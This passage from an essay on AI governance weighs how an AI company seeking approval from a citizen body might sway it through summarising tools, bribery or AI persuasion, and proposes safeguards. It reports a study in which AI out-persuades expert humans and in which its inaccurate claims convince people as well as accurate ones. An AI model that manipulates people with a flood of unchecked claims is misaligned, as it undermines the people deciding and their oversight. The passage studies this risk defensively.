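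AI tools that summarise discussions can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a general category or leave them out. Tools that tailor briefings to each reader can also give people in the same discussion different facts.

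Weinberg adds that a few private companies, mainly large AI laboratories and civic technology firms, control the systems behind these tools, and one of them might be the company asking for permission. He would have independent testers check that a tool preserves minority views about as well as human summarisers do, and would ban any that failed. For 150 people, human note-takers are probably simpler.

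Lobbyists could also approach members directly. Bribery would be risky for a company because it would have to make several offers. In the imagined August vote, the company was seven votes short. If each member it approached had a 30% chance of reporting the offer, it would have an 8% chance of making seven offers without anyone reporting it. A generous reward for reporting would lower that chance further. Persuasion is a more likely danger, since it is legal and a company can openly try it on every member.

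### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

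The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard because the best could win £1,000. They included the winners of a persuasion tournament, fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
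|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In the fourth, where participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI raised over three times as much as the fundraisers for Save the Children.

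The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to their length and speed. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people's opinions moved, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner had made things up.

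Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans. In the August vote, the company needed to convert only seven of 67 opponents, or about one in ten. But the study's participants had heard only one side. Members would have spent weekends questioning witnesses from both sides and arguing with each other face to face, so they should be harder to persuade. Opponents could use AI too, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

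The effect had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The original shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. An AI company would therefore gain little from a single conversation with a new member a year before a vote, but much more from one the night before. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect, which matters if a company has eighteen months of access to members.

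These results suggest some safeguards:

- The company could answer members' questions only in writing, within a word limit, and an independent checker could verify each factual claim before the members read it.
- Contact between the company and members could stop entirely in the last week or two before a vote.
- Members who wanted to use a chatbot could have one from a supplier with no stake in the decision, and auditors could read its logs.

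No rule could stop members from asking their own chatbots about the vote at home, but the organisers could at least warn them about the study's results before the hearings began.

### Is a standing body an easier target?

If milestones come seven months apart, lobbyists would have about 32,000 person-days of access to 150 permanent members between votes. With a new jury of 400 people serving ten days, they would have 4,000. The company seeking approval would also know most of the permanent members' names well in advance, and could learn who was worried about their job or impressed by medical research.

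A standing body has defences that a jury lacks, though. It can remember what a company promised last time, keep a public register of its members' contacts with companies, and employ investigators. It could also earn public trust over several decisions, especially if it had sometimes refused approval, whereas each new jury would be unknown to the public.

A standing body could guard against bribery as the Athenians did. In the fourth century BC they assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. A body of 300 could hear all the evidence together and draw the 150 voters just before the ballot. A company that needed seven more votes would then have to bribe about fourteen members. If each had the same 30% chance of reporting the bribe, the company would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice.
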